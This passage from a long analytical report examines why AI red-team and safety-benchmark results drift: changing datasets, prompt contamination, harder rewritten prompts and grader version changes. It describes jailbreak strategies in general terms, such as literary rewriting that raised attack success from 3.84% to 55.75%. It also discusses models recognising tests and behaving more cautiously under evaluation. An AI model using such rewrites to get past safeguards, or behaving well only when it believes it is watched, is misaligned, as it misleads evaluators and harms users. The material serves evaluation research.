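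Microsoft has since moved to an interface where operators request datasets by short names such as "harmbench". Microsoft's *pyrit datasets* shows that caching is still on by default. The choice between a commit and a branch is now inside PyRIT, where an operator would have to look for it. A program that names no dataset receives all of them, and the collection is growing. Microsoft's list of 65 names, generated on 22 May 2026, includes none from 0DIN, but on 18 June Thal described six fixed 0DIN datasets and a live feed as part of PyRIT.

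Microsoft's *Contributing Datasets to PyRIT* recommends a remote loader when a dataset "updates frequently and you want the latest version", and its example loads a Hugging Face dataset without pinning a revision. The guide also lets contributors store data in PyRIT's own repository if the licence allows Microsoft to redistribute it. Contributors can review these files, which are versioned with PyRIT.

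Even when a test set is pinned, the code that loads it can change. In November 2025, Microsoft's HarmBench loader attached every harm category to every prompt, so nobody could use those labels to calculate an attack success rate for chemical weapons alone, for example. If Microsoft corrected this, results by category would change even though the HarmBench file had not.

When operators add a dataset to PyRIT's database, PyRIT stores a hash of each prompt's text. Comparing the hashes from two runs would show which prompts had been added, removed or changed, but not whether the graders had changed.

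### New attacks or the same attacks again

Promptfoo uses a language model to write many of its test prompts from the operator's description of the application, so two runs with the same configuration can contain different attacks. *Detecting Model Drift with Red Teaming*, Promptfoo's guide to noticing changes in a model's behaviour, advises teams that want to compare results over time to save the generated tests and rerun them with the command "redteam eval", because new tests "can mask or simulate drift". It also suggests generating new tests every week or month to keep up with current attacks.

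That is good advice, but the guide's sample pipeline doesn't clearly follow it. The nightly job uses "redteam run", which Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* describes as a shortcut for generating tests and then running them. The job starts on a fresh machine and keeps only the results, so it will probably generate new tests every night unless the team has stored the earlier ones with its code. A later example in the guide uses "redteam eval" instead.

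The difference can decide whether a product passes. The nightly job stops the build if the attack success rate is above 15%. Suppose the true rate, over all the prompts that Promptfoo might write, is 18%, and each night's test has 100 new, independent prompts. The product should fail, but it would pass by chance about one night in four. Saving one set of prompts prevents a change in the prompts from being mistaken for a change in the product. But the saved set may happen to be easy, and every later test that uses it will then be easy too.

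Saving the prompts does not keep the rest of the suite from changing. Like Promptfoo's other sample pipelines, the one in the guide runs the "latest" version of the tool, so prompts saved last month run on this month's software. The guide recommends keeping the configuration under version control, but its sample configuration doesn't specify a Promptfoo version.

Some attacks are also hard to save. The guide's baseline includes a strategy called "jailbreak:meta", in which an attacking model uses the results of its earlier attempts to select the next one for the target. A saved test can preserve the goal of such an attack, but probably not every message. Another strategy, "retry", adds earlier failures to the suite. A product that failed many tests in March would then be tested on a harder set in June than one that had failed few, so the two products' attack success rates would no longer be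 comparable.

The models that generate and grade the tests can also change. According to Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy*, the company's servers do both jobs if the operator has neither an OpenAI key nor a suitable ChatGPT login. With a key, most of this work runs through the operator's own OpenAI account. Adding a key to a build machine can therefore change both the attacker and the grader, with no edit to the test configuration. Some parts run on Promptfoo's servers in either case, including the plugins for harmful content and two of the three attack strategies in the drift guide's baseline. Pinning the Promptfoo package does not stop those parts from changing. The company's on-premises product, which runs all the models inside the customer's network, offers more control.

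A team using Promptfoo might try to hold the grader constant by choosing a model in the "redteam.provider" setting, but Promptfoo's documentation is inconsistent about what that setting controls. The configuration guide says it controls both attack generation and grading, while *Configuring Inference* says it controls grading but not generation. If the configuration guide is right, a team that sets its grader this way also changes the model that writes its attacks, and can't compare its next result with its last one.

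### The case for a live feed

0DIN uses a live threat feed instead of re-running saved tests. Thal argues that a fixed dataset is only a snapshot and that a threat feed is useful only if it's live. In June 2026, 0DIN's feed contained more than 800 reports and 1,300 sample prompts and was growing.

There are good reasons to keep updating the attacks. Attackers can use a jailbreak as soon as they learn of it, and a pack from March doesn't include one discovered in April. New attacks are also less likely to be contaminated than those in an old public pack. And a release gate is for deciding whether a product is safe enough to ship today. On this view, keeping results on old attacks comparable over time is less urgent than testing new ones. If a newly disclosed jailbreak gets a banking assistant to reveal account details, the team should stop the release even if the attack success rate has improved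 since March.

Each prompt in the feed comes with its category, severity, disclosure date and the models it affected, so a team can trace a failure to a known attack and judge how much it matters. The loader also stops with an error if the operator has no access key. If it returned an empty dataset instead, the test would have no failures, and a carelessly written script could report that as a pass.

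Changes in the threat landscape, which Thal gives as the explanation, account for only part of the difference between one week's download and the next. The downloads also differ because of who submitted reports to 0DIN and which models they chose to attack, and neither has much to do with the product under test.

The cost comes when a team reads the feed's results as a trend. In this invented example, the feed grows by 500 prompts between March and June, most of them written for other companies' models:

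| Run | Prompts | Unsafe responses | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, whole feed | 1,300 | 65 | 5.0% |
| June, the same 1,300 prompts | 1,300 | 78 | 6.0% |
| June, new prompts only | 500 | 5 | 1.0% |
| June, whole feed | 1,800 | 83 | 4.6% |

The overall rate fell from 5.0% to 4.6%, although the product did worse on the prompts both runs shared. If the new prompts had been especially effective against this product, the overall rate could have risen even though the product had improved.

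A team can avoid this by saving a copy of each download and reporting old and new prompts separately. The disclosure dates help with the split, but they show when 0DIN released an attack, not when a particular machine first ran it. The loader adds new prompts to those already on the machine, so the team has to make its copy before the next download. 0DIN's six fixed datasets in PyRIT could serve as the stable part of the test, with the feed run alongside them. That takes more computing time and gives the team two numbers to interpret, but it keeps the live feed's main advantage.

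### From possible drift to a misled gate

Documentation and code are strong evidence that a test can change while a pipeline is using it, and that its makers often intend this, but they reveal little about how often such changes have led a gate to pass a product it should have stopped. They also don't establish whether operators more often follow the advice to keep versions fixed or copy the sample commands with "latest" in them. If garak's scores usually get worse with each version, upgrades should cause more false alarms than false passes. It is not known which way scores usually move for the other tools.

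Documentation can also be out of date, as Promptfoo's conflicting accounts of one setting suggest. Source code is more reliable, but only for its own version.

To count how many release decisions were misled by changed tests, someone would need records of what each run contained, and would then have to rerun the old suite to see whether the decision changed. Vendors are unlikely to have those records. Promptfoo's usage data, for example, can include the software version and the types of attack in a run, but not the generated tests or the model's responses. The company could see from those data that a customer had moved to a new version between two runs, but not whether the old tests would have stopped the release.

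## Experiments that compare old public prompts with new ones

A saved test set lets an operator compare one run with the next, but it can't show whether a system that passes would also handle new prompts. Most safety benchmarks are exposed to this problem. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 170 test known risks with triggers chosen in advance.

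Several research groups have given the same systems both old public prompts and new ones, and many systems did much worse on the new ones. Contamination could produce such a drop, but so could three other causes:

- Contamination: the system learned to refuse the old prompts because they were in its training data.
- Over-fitting to a style: the training data contained other prompts written in the same manner, such as short and blunt requests, and the system learned to refuse that manner of asking.
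- Harder prompts: the new prompts would be harder for any system, including one that had seen neither set.
- Test recognition: the system behaves more cautiously when a prompt looks like part of a test.

An operator would respond differently to a gap between old and new results depending on its cause. New prompts in the old style would address contamination but not over-fitting to that style. They also wouldn't stop a model from recognizing the test if they still looked like one. If the model does worse only because the new prompts are harder, the old result may still be sound for the attacks it covers.

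### Three large drops

A guardrail is a classifier that screens requests before they reach a language model. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten freely available guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. The public prompts included jailbreaks shared online in 2022 and 2023. About half of the new ones put a harmful request in a professional setting, such as a research project or a company's security check. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but scored 33.8% on the new ones, a drop of 57.2 points. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B dropped by only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

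*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) compared 24 models' safety scores on a public leaderboard with their scores on prompts generated for the study. The leaderboard score averages nine public tests. To make the new prompts, a language model wrote harmful requests based on reports of real incidents involving AI, and automatic checks removed requests that were off topic or badly formed. A model's score on the new prompts is the share it refused or otherwise answered safely. The best and worst models were 14.1 points apart on the leaderboard and 47.7 points apart on the new prompts.

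Five models scored at least 93% on the leaderboard and below 70% on the generated prompts. They are the first five in this table:

| Model | Leaderboard | Generated prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.3% | 68.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 69.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 97.0% | 68.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.8% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.1% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 95.6% | 96.9% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 85.6% | 99.1% |

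The paper's rankings list three of these models as "Grok 4", "Gemini 3" and "GPT-5", but its appendix shows they were the lighter versions named here. The last two rows show that the new prompts didn't defeat every model. Qwen3.5 27B had the lowest leaderboard score of the 14 models in the main ranking and came third on the generated prompts.

Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, kept the harmful requests from AILuminate, the MLCommons test whose demo set PyRIT can download, but changed how they were asked. A language model rewrote each request in a literary or scholarly style and placed it inside an interpretation task. The team ran the resulting benchmark of 7,047 items on 31 models. Attack success was 3.84% on the original prompts and 55.75% overall on the benchmark (the paper also gives 55.14% for the rewritten prompts). A product with the first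 rate would easily pass Promptfoo's sample limit of 15%, while one with the second would fail by a wide margin.

### Averages that mix unlike items

In two of the three studies, the old and new scores don't measure quite the same thing, which complicates any explanation of these drops.

Young's accuracy figure counts harmful prompts that a guardrail blocks and harmless prompts that it lets through. By Young's totals, 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guardrail that lets almost everything through will therefore do better on the public set, even if the harmful prompts in both sets are equally hard. LlamaGuard-3-8B came close to this, accepting 97.3% of the harmless prompts and blocking only 21.8% of the harmful ones over the whole test.

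The published figures allow a rough correction, on the assumption that a guardrail treats harmless prompts the same way in both sets. LlamaGuard-3-8B was right on 51.1% of the public prompts, or 664 of them. About 486 of those were harmless prompts (97.3% of 500), which leaves 178 of the 800 harmful ones, or 22%. The same calculation for the new set gives 26 of 135, or 19%. Here are the results for four guardrails:

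| Guardrail | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts blocked, public (estimate) | Harmful prompts blocked, new (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% | 38% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |

The different mix of prompts explains most of LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point drop and none of Qwen3Guard-8B's. These estimates are approximate, partly because Young's breakdown by source lists 100 more harmless prompts than the totals do, but that discrepancy is too small to explain a 60-point gap. By the same estimates, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B blocked only about half of the harmful prompts in both sets, and it also blocked a third of the harmless ones. Young describes it as the guardrail that generalised best, but its gap may be small because it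 already did poorly on the public prompts.

The leaderboard that Deniz and colleagues used has a different mix of tests. Seven of its nine safety tests measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, and the other two use a classifier to look for harmful language in the model's output. Deniz and colleagues found that models that refuse a great deal do well on the refusal tests and worse on the classifier tests, while talkative models do the reverse. The two tendencies cancel out in the average.

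They measured this with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) ÷ all pairs

A τ of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they agree no more than chance. The τ between the nine-test average and the generated prompts was −0.016. With the seven refusal tests alone it was 0.670, which means about 84% of pairs of models were in the same order, so the old refusal tests were a fairly good guide to which models would do better on new prompts. Averaging in the other two tests hid this, so the near-zero correlation isn't evidence that the old prompts had gone stale.

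The effect is less clear on another leaderboard, HELM Safety. When Deniz and colleagues repeated the analysis there with ten models, the overall mean agreed with the new ranking slightly better (τ = 0.600) than the refusal tests alone did (0.511).

Mixing output tests with refusal tests can't explain the fall in the five models' scores, though. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 93.1% over the nine tests. If all nine count equally, its average on the seven refusal tests was at least (9 × 93.1 − 200) ÷ 7, or 91.1%, even if it scored 100% on both output tests. The minimum is higher for the other four models. All five therefore went from at least 91% on the old refusal tests to between 52% and 70% on the new prompts. The refusal tests largely preserved the order of the models, which matters for a leaderboard, but a pass/fail gate depends on the scores themselves, which were much lower on the new prompts.

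### Newer or merely harder

One reason for that fall is how Deniz and colleagues chose their prompts. They preferred prompts that separate models well, and ranked each one by p(1 − p), where p is the share of models on a selection panel that handled it safely. This value is highest when half the panel fails. A set chosen this way tends to give models lower scores and a wider spread than an ordinary test would, whether or not the old tests had leaked.

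Selection probably isn't the whole explanation. The panel didn't include the models in the final ranking, and when the team drew prompts at random from the same pool of candidates, 85% of model pairs still differed by more than a point, compared with 94% for the selected set. However, the pool had itself been steered towards a target difficulty, because three small models attempted each batch and their results guided what the generator wrote next.

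The same study shows that new questions can also be easier. Besides safety, it covered factual errors, leaks of private data and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). For factual errors and over-refusal, all 14 models in the main rankings scored higher on newly generated questions than on the leaderboard. GPT-5 mini, for example, scored 83.9% on the leaderboard's factual questions and 92.9% on the new ones. The scoring rules may account for some of the difference, but newness alone doesn't lower a score.

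Galisai and colleagues control for topic better than the other two studies, because each rewritten prompt has the same harmful aim as an original. But they deliberately put the request in an unfamiliar style and also give the model a demanding analytical task that competes with the instruction to refuse, so their 52-point gap can't be attributed to style alone. An experiment could separate the two effects by giving models the same analytical task with the request in plain words.

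Anthropic's models still responded safely to most of the rewritten prompts. Their rate of unsafe answers was 16.73%, 14 points higher than for the originals, while the rate for Moonshot AI's models rose by 72.5 points. A difference that large between developers suggests that training strongly affects how models respond to the rewritten prompts.

Another doubt is whether all of Young's new prompts were harmful. One, which Young gives as an example of a hard case, asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, the practice of tricking people into giving away access. Many readers would consider that a sensible question. If they are right, the test counts a mistake when a guardrail correctly lets the prompt through. The annotators agreed closely with one another, so the issue is how the study defines a harmful prompt. Young also chose the attack styles expected to succeed.

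Error rates also vary widely among public prompts. Across all ten guardrails, Young found error rates of 9% to 28% for the harm categories in JailbreakBench, but 57% for the jailbreaks collected from the web. Both sets had been public for some time, so the difference can't be explained by developers having had no chance to see the harder set.

Harder prompts spoil a comparison meant to demonstrate contamination, but their results are useful to an operator deciding whether to ship. Attackers can choose harder prompts too, and the rewriting that Galisai and colleagues describe is automated. The 3.84% attack success rate was accurate for blunt requests, but it gives false assurance when read as the rate for harmful requests in general.

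### Changing only the words

A simpler way to check for memorised prompts is to reword them and change nothing else. If a system refuses a request only because it has learned the published sentence, it should refuse a paraphrase less often.

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) made such a comparison in *How I Aligned Your Model* while building a multilingual test. They took 200 requests from HarmBench, replaced the harmful terms with slots, translated the templates into 60 languages and refilled the slots. Each request had one main template and two paraphrases per language. Overall, the paraphrases had a lower attack success rate than the main template for six of the seven models. For the seventh, GPT-OSS-20B, the paraphrases' rate was 0.01 points higher. The largest change was for Apertus-70B, whose rate fell from 15.0% to 11.8%.

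The results are more mixed when requests are compared individually. For four of the models, more combinations of request and language favored the paraphrases than favored the main template. The reverse was true for one model, and the other two showed no significant difference. These counts can disagree with the overall rates because a few combinations with many successes can heavily influence a total. The results suggest that paraphrasing didn't raise attack success on HarmBench overall, but not that it never helped an attacker.

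The main template isn't the public wording either, since it is usually a translation and always has refilled slots. Another comparison in the same study comes closer to testing memorised sentences. Neuwinger and colleagues also ran the 200 original English sentences, untouched, alongside English versions made with the templates:

| Model | Original sentences | Templated English versions |
|---|---|---|
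| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 8.0% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0% | 0.3% |

If these models had learned to refuse little beyond the published sentences, the left-hand column should be much lower than the right. It is higher for five of the eight models. For the other three, the columns differ by at most 0.3 points, which is too little to interpret with 200 originals, since a model that scores zero on 200 prompts could still have a true rate of up to about 1.5%. The refilled terms may be milder than the ones they replaced, but the table is still some evidence against the view that models pass HarmBench mainly by remembering it.

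Paraphrasing did matter for requests derived from WildGuardMix, a public training set for safety classifiers. Paraphrases had higher attack success than the main template for all seven models, by up to 3.7 points. Neuwinger and colleagues suggest that the form of the prompts explains the difference from HarmBench. A HarmBench request is one direct sentence, and a paraphrase mostly restates it. Many WildGuardMix prompts are long set-ups designed to mislead the model, and a paraphrase alters the set-up. If so, framing matters more than exact wording, which fits the large effect that Galisai and colleagues found when they deliberately changed the framing.

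Changing the language had a bigger effect than either. Olmo-3.1-32B gave no unsafe answers to the 200 English sentences, but its attack success rate over all the translated versions was 13.7%.

Results on individual questions can also change when the average doesn't. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Same Question, Different Answers*, with factual and mathematical questions rather than safety prompts. They gave 13 models questions from four public benchmarks, along with rewordings that had passed two automatic checks for equal meaning, using settings that remove random variation. GPT-4o solved 79.2% of one set of mathematics problems in the original wording. Its majority answer across all the wordings was right just as often, but the two answers differed on 9.7% of the problems.

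Models often answered the original prompt correctly but failed on paraphrases, a pattern people associate with contamination. They also often did the reverse, which memorisation can't explain. Faghih and colleagues conclude that some apparent signs of contamination may be sensitivity to wording.

An operator who rewords an old prompt pack should therefore count how many verdicts change in each direction. Suppose 30 change from safe to unsafe. If 28 others change from unsafe to safe, the system is probably just sensitive to wording. If only 3 do, the system seems to have had some protection specific to the published wording.

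One of the four benchmarks, a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K, did show a consistent decline. All 13 models had lower average accuracy across the wordings than on the originals, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. This could be a sign of contamination, but it could also come from faulty paraphrases. Human annotators judged that only 92.4% of the GSM8K pairs they checked asked exactly the same thing, and if a reworded problem has a different answer, a model that solves it correctly gets no credit.

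### How a safety test could leak

In mathematics, a model can repeat answers it saw in contaminated training data. But a public list of harmful requests usually contains no refusals to copy, so training on a web page with such a list wouldn't obviously make a model safer. Leakage seems more likely to matter during safety tuning, when developers train a model on harmful requests paired with the refusals they want, and public benchmarks are a convenient source of those requests. Guardrails are closer to the mathematical case, because public collections often include the label a guardrail has to produce for each prompt, harmful or harmless.

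This suspicion is common in the industry. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* quoted Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, as saying that if every model scores 95% on a cybersecurity benchmark, companies may be training on the test. High scores alone don't prove this, because the test may have become too easy.

The most direct way to detect contamination is to search the training data for the test items and near copies of them, which outsiders can rarely do. A tester who has access to a model's word-by-word probabilities can instead calculate perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. If perplexity is much lower for the published wording than for equivalent rewordings, the model was probably trained on the published version. Many companies that host models don't provide these probabilities. Even when they do, this check can show only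 that the model was trained on the text, and training on a harmful request doesn't necessarily teach a model to refuse it.

Comparisons of old and new prompts measure behaviour. Young suggests that contamination may explain the drop in the guardrails' performance but acknowledges that the study can't prove it, because differences between the two sets of prompts could also have caused the drop.

### When a system recognises a test

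A system might also behave well on a test because it has learned what tests look like, even if it hasn't seen the particular prompts. A harmful request with no surrounding conversation, sent hundreds of times in slightly different forms, doesn't much resemble ordinary use. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, told Axios that models are learning to tell when they are being evaluated, and that testers then have to work out how a model would behave when it doesn't think it is being tested.

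That is an expert's account, not a measurement, and it concerned the most advanced models, which most of the studies above didn't test. None of the three large drops is good evidence that the models recognized the tests. The rewritten prompts from Galisai and colleagues are as unlike everyday requests as the originals, so comparing the two doesn't compare a test with normal use. The generated prompts in SSP-Bench also reach the model as single questions.

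If a model behaves differently because it recognizes a test, replacing old prompts with new ones of the same kind won't reveal it. A better check would be to give the model the same request twice, once as a bare prompt and once inside a realistic session with earlier messages, files and tools. The realistic version may also be harder, so the tester would need to run both versions on a model that shows no sign of telling tests from real use, for comparison.

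### A design that would separate the causes

Each explanation predicts a different pattern when a tester changes one thing at a time. The table shows what should happen to the failure rate, compared with the old prompts in their original wording:

| Cause | Old prompts, reworded | New prompts, old style, equally hard | New prompts, new style, equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Rises, unless training included rewordings | Rises | Rises |
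| Over-fitting to a style | Little change | Little change | Rises |
| Harder prompts | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Test recognition | Little change | Little change | Rises if the prompts no longer look like a test |

The difficult part is making sure that the new prompts are equally hard. Testers can't judge this from the system under test, because its results are what they are trying to explain. They need a reference system that has seen neither set. Suppose, in an invented example, that the system under test fails 4% of the old prompts and 20% of the new ones, while the reference system fails 15% and 25%:

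Gap for the system under test: 20 − 4 = 16 points

Gap for the reference system: 25 − 15 = 10 points

Difference: 16 − 10 = 6 points

The new prompts are harder even for a system with no exposure to the old ones, which accounts for perhaps 10 of the 16 points. Contamination or over-fitting might explain the other 6. Subtracting in this way gives only a rough estimate, particularly for failure rates near zero, where a system has little room to improve.

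Dated prompts can help supply the reference. If the same people write prompts by the same method every month, a prompt from January is old for a model whose training ended in June and new for one whose training ended the previous December. Each model then serves as a check on the other. If each model's failures rise suddenly on prompts written after its own cut-off date, that would point to contamination, because the prompts' style and average difficulty should not change on that date. Yu and colleagues recommend that benchmark developers check for contamination and track how long their tests remain valid, and recorded dates would help with both.

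The strongest design controls the training data. A researcher could write 400 harmful prompts, choose 200 at random, and tune a model to refuse those. Because the split is random, the two halves should be equally hard, so if the model then refuses the 200 training prompts more often than the other 200, the difference is due to memorisation. If it also refuses the other 200 more often than an untuned copy does, it has learned something more general, which may be the style of the prompts or the harm in them. Testing it on a third set of harmful prompts, written in a different style, would help to distinguish these two explanations.

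Neuwinger and colleagues carried out part of such an experiment. They tuned several models on prompts and answers built from 2,000 WildGuardMix requests, then tested them on 500 other requests from the same source and on the HarmBench requests, with both test sets in the same template format as the training data. They also used two outside tests, AyaRT and PolyTox. These are the rates of unsafe answers before and after the first stage of tuning:

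| Model | WildGuardMix, held-out requests | HarmBench | AyaRT | PolyTox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 15.1% → 1.5% | 21.5% → 4.3% | 2.1% → 2.6% | 7.0% → 7.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.5% → 0.7% | 15.9% → 1.7% | 0.8% → 0.6% | 4.4% → 6.7% |
| Apertus-8B | 10.5% → 2.3% | 10.3% → 3.0% | 0.7% → 1.1% | 4.7% → 11.7% |

The large improvements in the first two columns can't come from memorising test items during this tuning, because the team kept every descendant of a test request out of the training data. The models learned something that carried over to new requests in the same format, including requests from a different source, but not to the outside tests. Apertus-8B's rates of unsafe answers fell by more than two thirds on prompts built like its training data, while its rate on PolyTox more than doubled. An operator who tested only with templated prompts would have seen only the improvement.

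This looks like overfitting to a style, although the outside tests use their own graders and may measure a different kind of harm. A second stage of tuning trained the models on comparisons between their own better and worse answers. It brought the PolyTox rates down again, to 5.7% for Olmo-3-7B, 6.1% for Llama-3.1-8B and 5.8% for Apertus-8B. The Llama and Apertus rates were still higher than before any tuning.

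To complete the design, a researcher would compare the tuned models' results on the 2,000 training requests with those on the 500 held-out ones, which would show how much training on the exact prompts adds. Because the developers of Apertus and Olmo publish their training data, a researcher could also search the models' earlier training data for HarmBench's 200 requests and see whether the models more often refuse the requests that appear there than the rest.

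## Experiments that hold the answers fixed and change the grader

A test result can change even when the prompts and the system under test stay the same, because the grader can change. Several research groups have isolated this effect by storing a set of answers and having two graders, or two versions of one grader, label them. Apart from random variation, any difference between the two sets of grades comes from the grader.

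### The Perspective service and the HELM rankings

Perspective is a free online service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. It scores text for toxicity from 0 to 1, where "toxic" means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Researchers testing language models usually counted an output as toxic if it scored above 0.5. Jigsaw retrained the model behind the service from time to time, and users could not keep using the old version.

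Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect by rescoring old text with the service. They started with RealToxicityPrompts, about 100,000 prompts that its makers had scored before September 2020. By February 2023, the number of prompts above the toxicity threshold had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. (The paper reports a 49% drop, but its counts give 46%.) About 10,000 prompts had gone from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 had gone the other way.

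Pozzobon and colleagues then examined HELM, a public comparison of language models from Stanford. HELM scored each model's outputs around the time the model joined and kept those scores, so different versions of Perspective had graded its 37 models. In April 2023, the researchers regraded all the stored outputs with the current version. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, which led to 24 changes in rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 10.7% to 9.0% and rose from 35th place to 23rd. Its text-davinci-002 stayed at 10.1% but dropped three places because other models' shares fell.

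The models' scores were close together, so small shifts moved them many places in the ranking. A change of 1.7 percentage points would matter less to most gates. The newer grades may also have been better, since Jigsaw retrained Perspective partly to correct faults, such as the high toxicity scores that an early version gave to sentences like "I am a gay man". Regrading showed that old and new scores weren't comparable, but it didn't establish which were right.

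Some researchers had mixed versions of the scoring service within a single test. They used the published scores to sort prompts into toxic and non-toxic groups, then scored the models' continuations with the current version. That version gives many of the "toxic" prompts low toxicity scores, so the models looked less toxic than they would have if one version had scored everything.

Jigsaw will run Perspective only until 31 December 2026 and won't help users move to a replacement, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service, 61 of which used it to evaluate language models. They point out that once it closes, nobody will be able to verify a published score by running the text again. As a partial remedy, they have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million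 pieces of text from 77 datasets, but this archive can't grade a new model's answers.

### Three replacements with fixed files

Many testers now use general-purpose language models as graders, and developers often release new versions of these models. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested the common assumption that a newer version will be stricter. They used downloadable models and fixed the exact files so that nothing could change during the study. The older and newer versions in each pair used the same prompt and settings to grade the same research proposals, which were derived from submissions to machine-learning conferences.

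| Replacement | Average score from the newer version | Share of the top 30% that changed | Part of that change beyond rerunning one version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Higher by 0.33 standard deviations | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | Lower by 0.11, possibly by chance | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 → 3.2 | Higher by 0.45 | 59% | 14 points |

Two of the three newer versions were more lenient, so the assumption failed. The last column comes from grading every proposal a second time with the same version. Mistral-Small 3.1 was already an erratic grader of these proposals, so about 45% of the selection would have changed even without an upgrade, compared with the 59% that changed with one. For Gemma, nearly all of the turnover came from the new version, although the average score hardly moved.

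Mistral-Small 3.2 had a worse problem. It gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so the selection of a top 30% depends largely on how the software breaks ties. The model had still processed the proposals properly, since it wrote a specific justification for each one, and when Zhang and Yang asked it to list defects without scoring, its lists separated sound proposals from flawed ones better than the older version's did. Rewording the prompt restored some of the spread in its scores. On 48 code-review items, the same version was more lenient than its predecessor but could still tell good work from bad. An operator therefore can't rely on a grader's general reputation and has to test it with the pipeline's own prompt and kind of material.

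Zhang and Yang describe a grader's score with a simple model:

score = g(w · z + b)

Here z stands for the grader's assessments of an item on criteria such as soundness and novelty, w for the weight it gives each criterion, b for its general leniency, and g for the step that turns the total into a number on the scale. A new version can change any of the last three, and each change needs a different response:

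- If only b changes, all items shift together and keep their order. The operator can calibrate the new scores against the old ones.
- If w changes, some items swap places. No conversion of the old scores can recover the new order, so the operator has to regrade the old items or keep the old grader.
- If g becomes nearly flat, most items get the same score, and the operator shouldn't use the new version for this task.

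Gemma's scores fit the second case. The newer version was stricter on weak proposals by 0.80 standard deviations and more lenient on strong ones by 0.43, and the two shifts nearly cancelled out in the average.

Zhang and Yang suggest making about 200 grading calls on a small set of well-understood items to tell these cases apart before switching graders. They tried this on a move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, which was stricter, and the test indicated that calibration was needed. On a larger set of proposals, the two versions placed 33% of items on opposite sides of the acceptance threshold. Calibration reduced this to 19%.

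### When a better grader is hard to find

An operator might accept some disruption if the new grader were more accurate. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared eight graders' judgments with human labels on four datasets. Four graders were Qwen3 models ranging from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, and four were successive releases from the Chinese developer MiniMax. In three of the datasets, the grader picked the better of two answers.

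Moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7% on LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky pairs, and also raised it on a set of everyday chatbot comparisons. Of the 18 differences tested between neighbouring models, only these two stayed significant after correction for multiple testing. On another dataset, the largest Qwen3 model scored 76.9% and the smallest 77.9%. No MiniMax release differed from the one before by more than 2.2 points on any dataset.

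Two graders with the same accuracy can still give different verdicts. If each judges 80% of pairs correctly, they can disagree on as many as 40% of pairs when their mistakes fall on different ones. A team that swapped one MiniMax release for the next might see no change in overall accuracy but still get different verdicts on the items that decide whether a model passes its gate.

Repeated grading also did little to improve a poor grader. When Yang and colleagues took a majority vote over five runs of the smallest Qwen3 model on LLMBar, accuracy rose only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because the runs mostly made the same mistakes. Even the newest MiniMax release changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, so a test with a pinned grader also needs to fix or randomise the answer order.

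### Five version changes on a hosting service

Many operators rent their graders instead of downloading them. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, studied 12 models on Amazon Bedrock, a service that hosts models from several companies. Sunkavalli registered the hypotheses and the analysis plan before collecting any data. Each model then graded 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The essays and the grading instructions stayed the same, so differences in the average score reflect how strict each grader was:

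| Version change | Shift in the average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts were too large to plausibly be due to chance, and they went in both directions. If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years, its average would have fallen by 133 points even if the students wrote equally well.

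These changes were between versions with different names, so an operator could at least notice them. But several of the names on the service were aliases, and a provider could have switched the model behind one without changing the name. To check, Sunkavalli had every grader rescore the same 12 essays at three points in the study, and found no hidden change in the data used for the five comparisons. Partway through the study, though, Claude Sonnet 4's provider restricted access to it and all 12 requests to it were refused, so recording its exact name wouldn't have helped an operator who needed to run it again.

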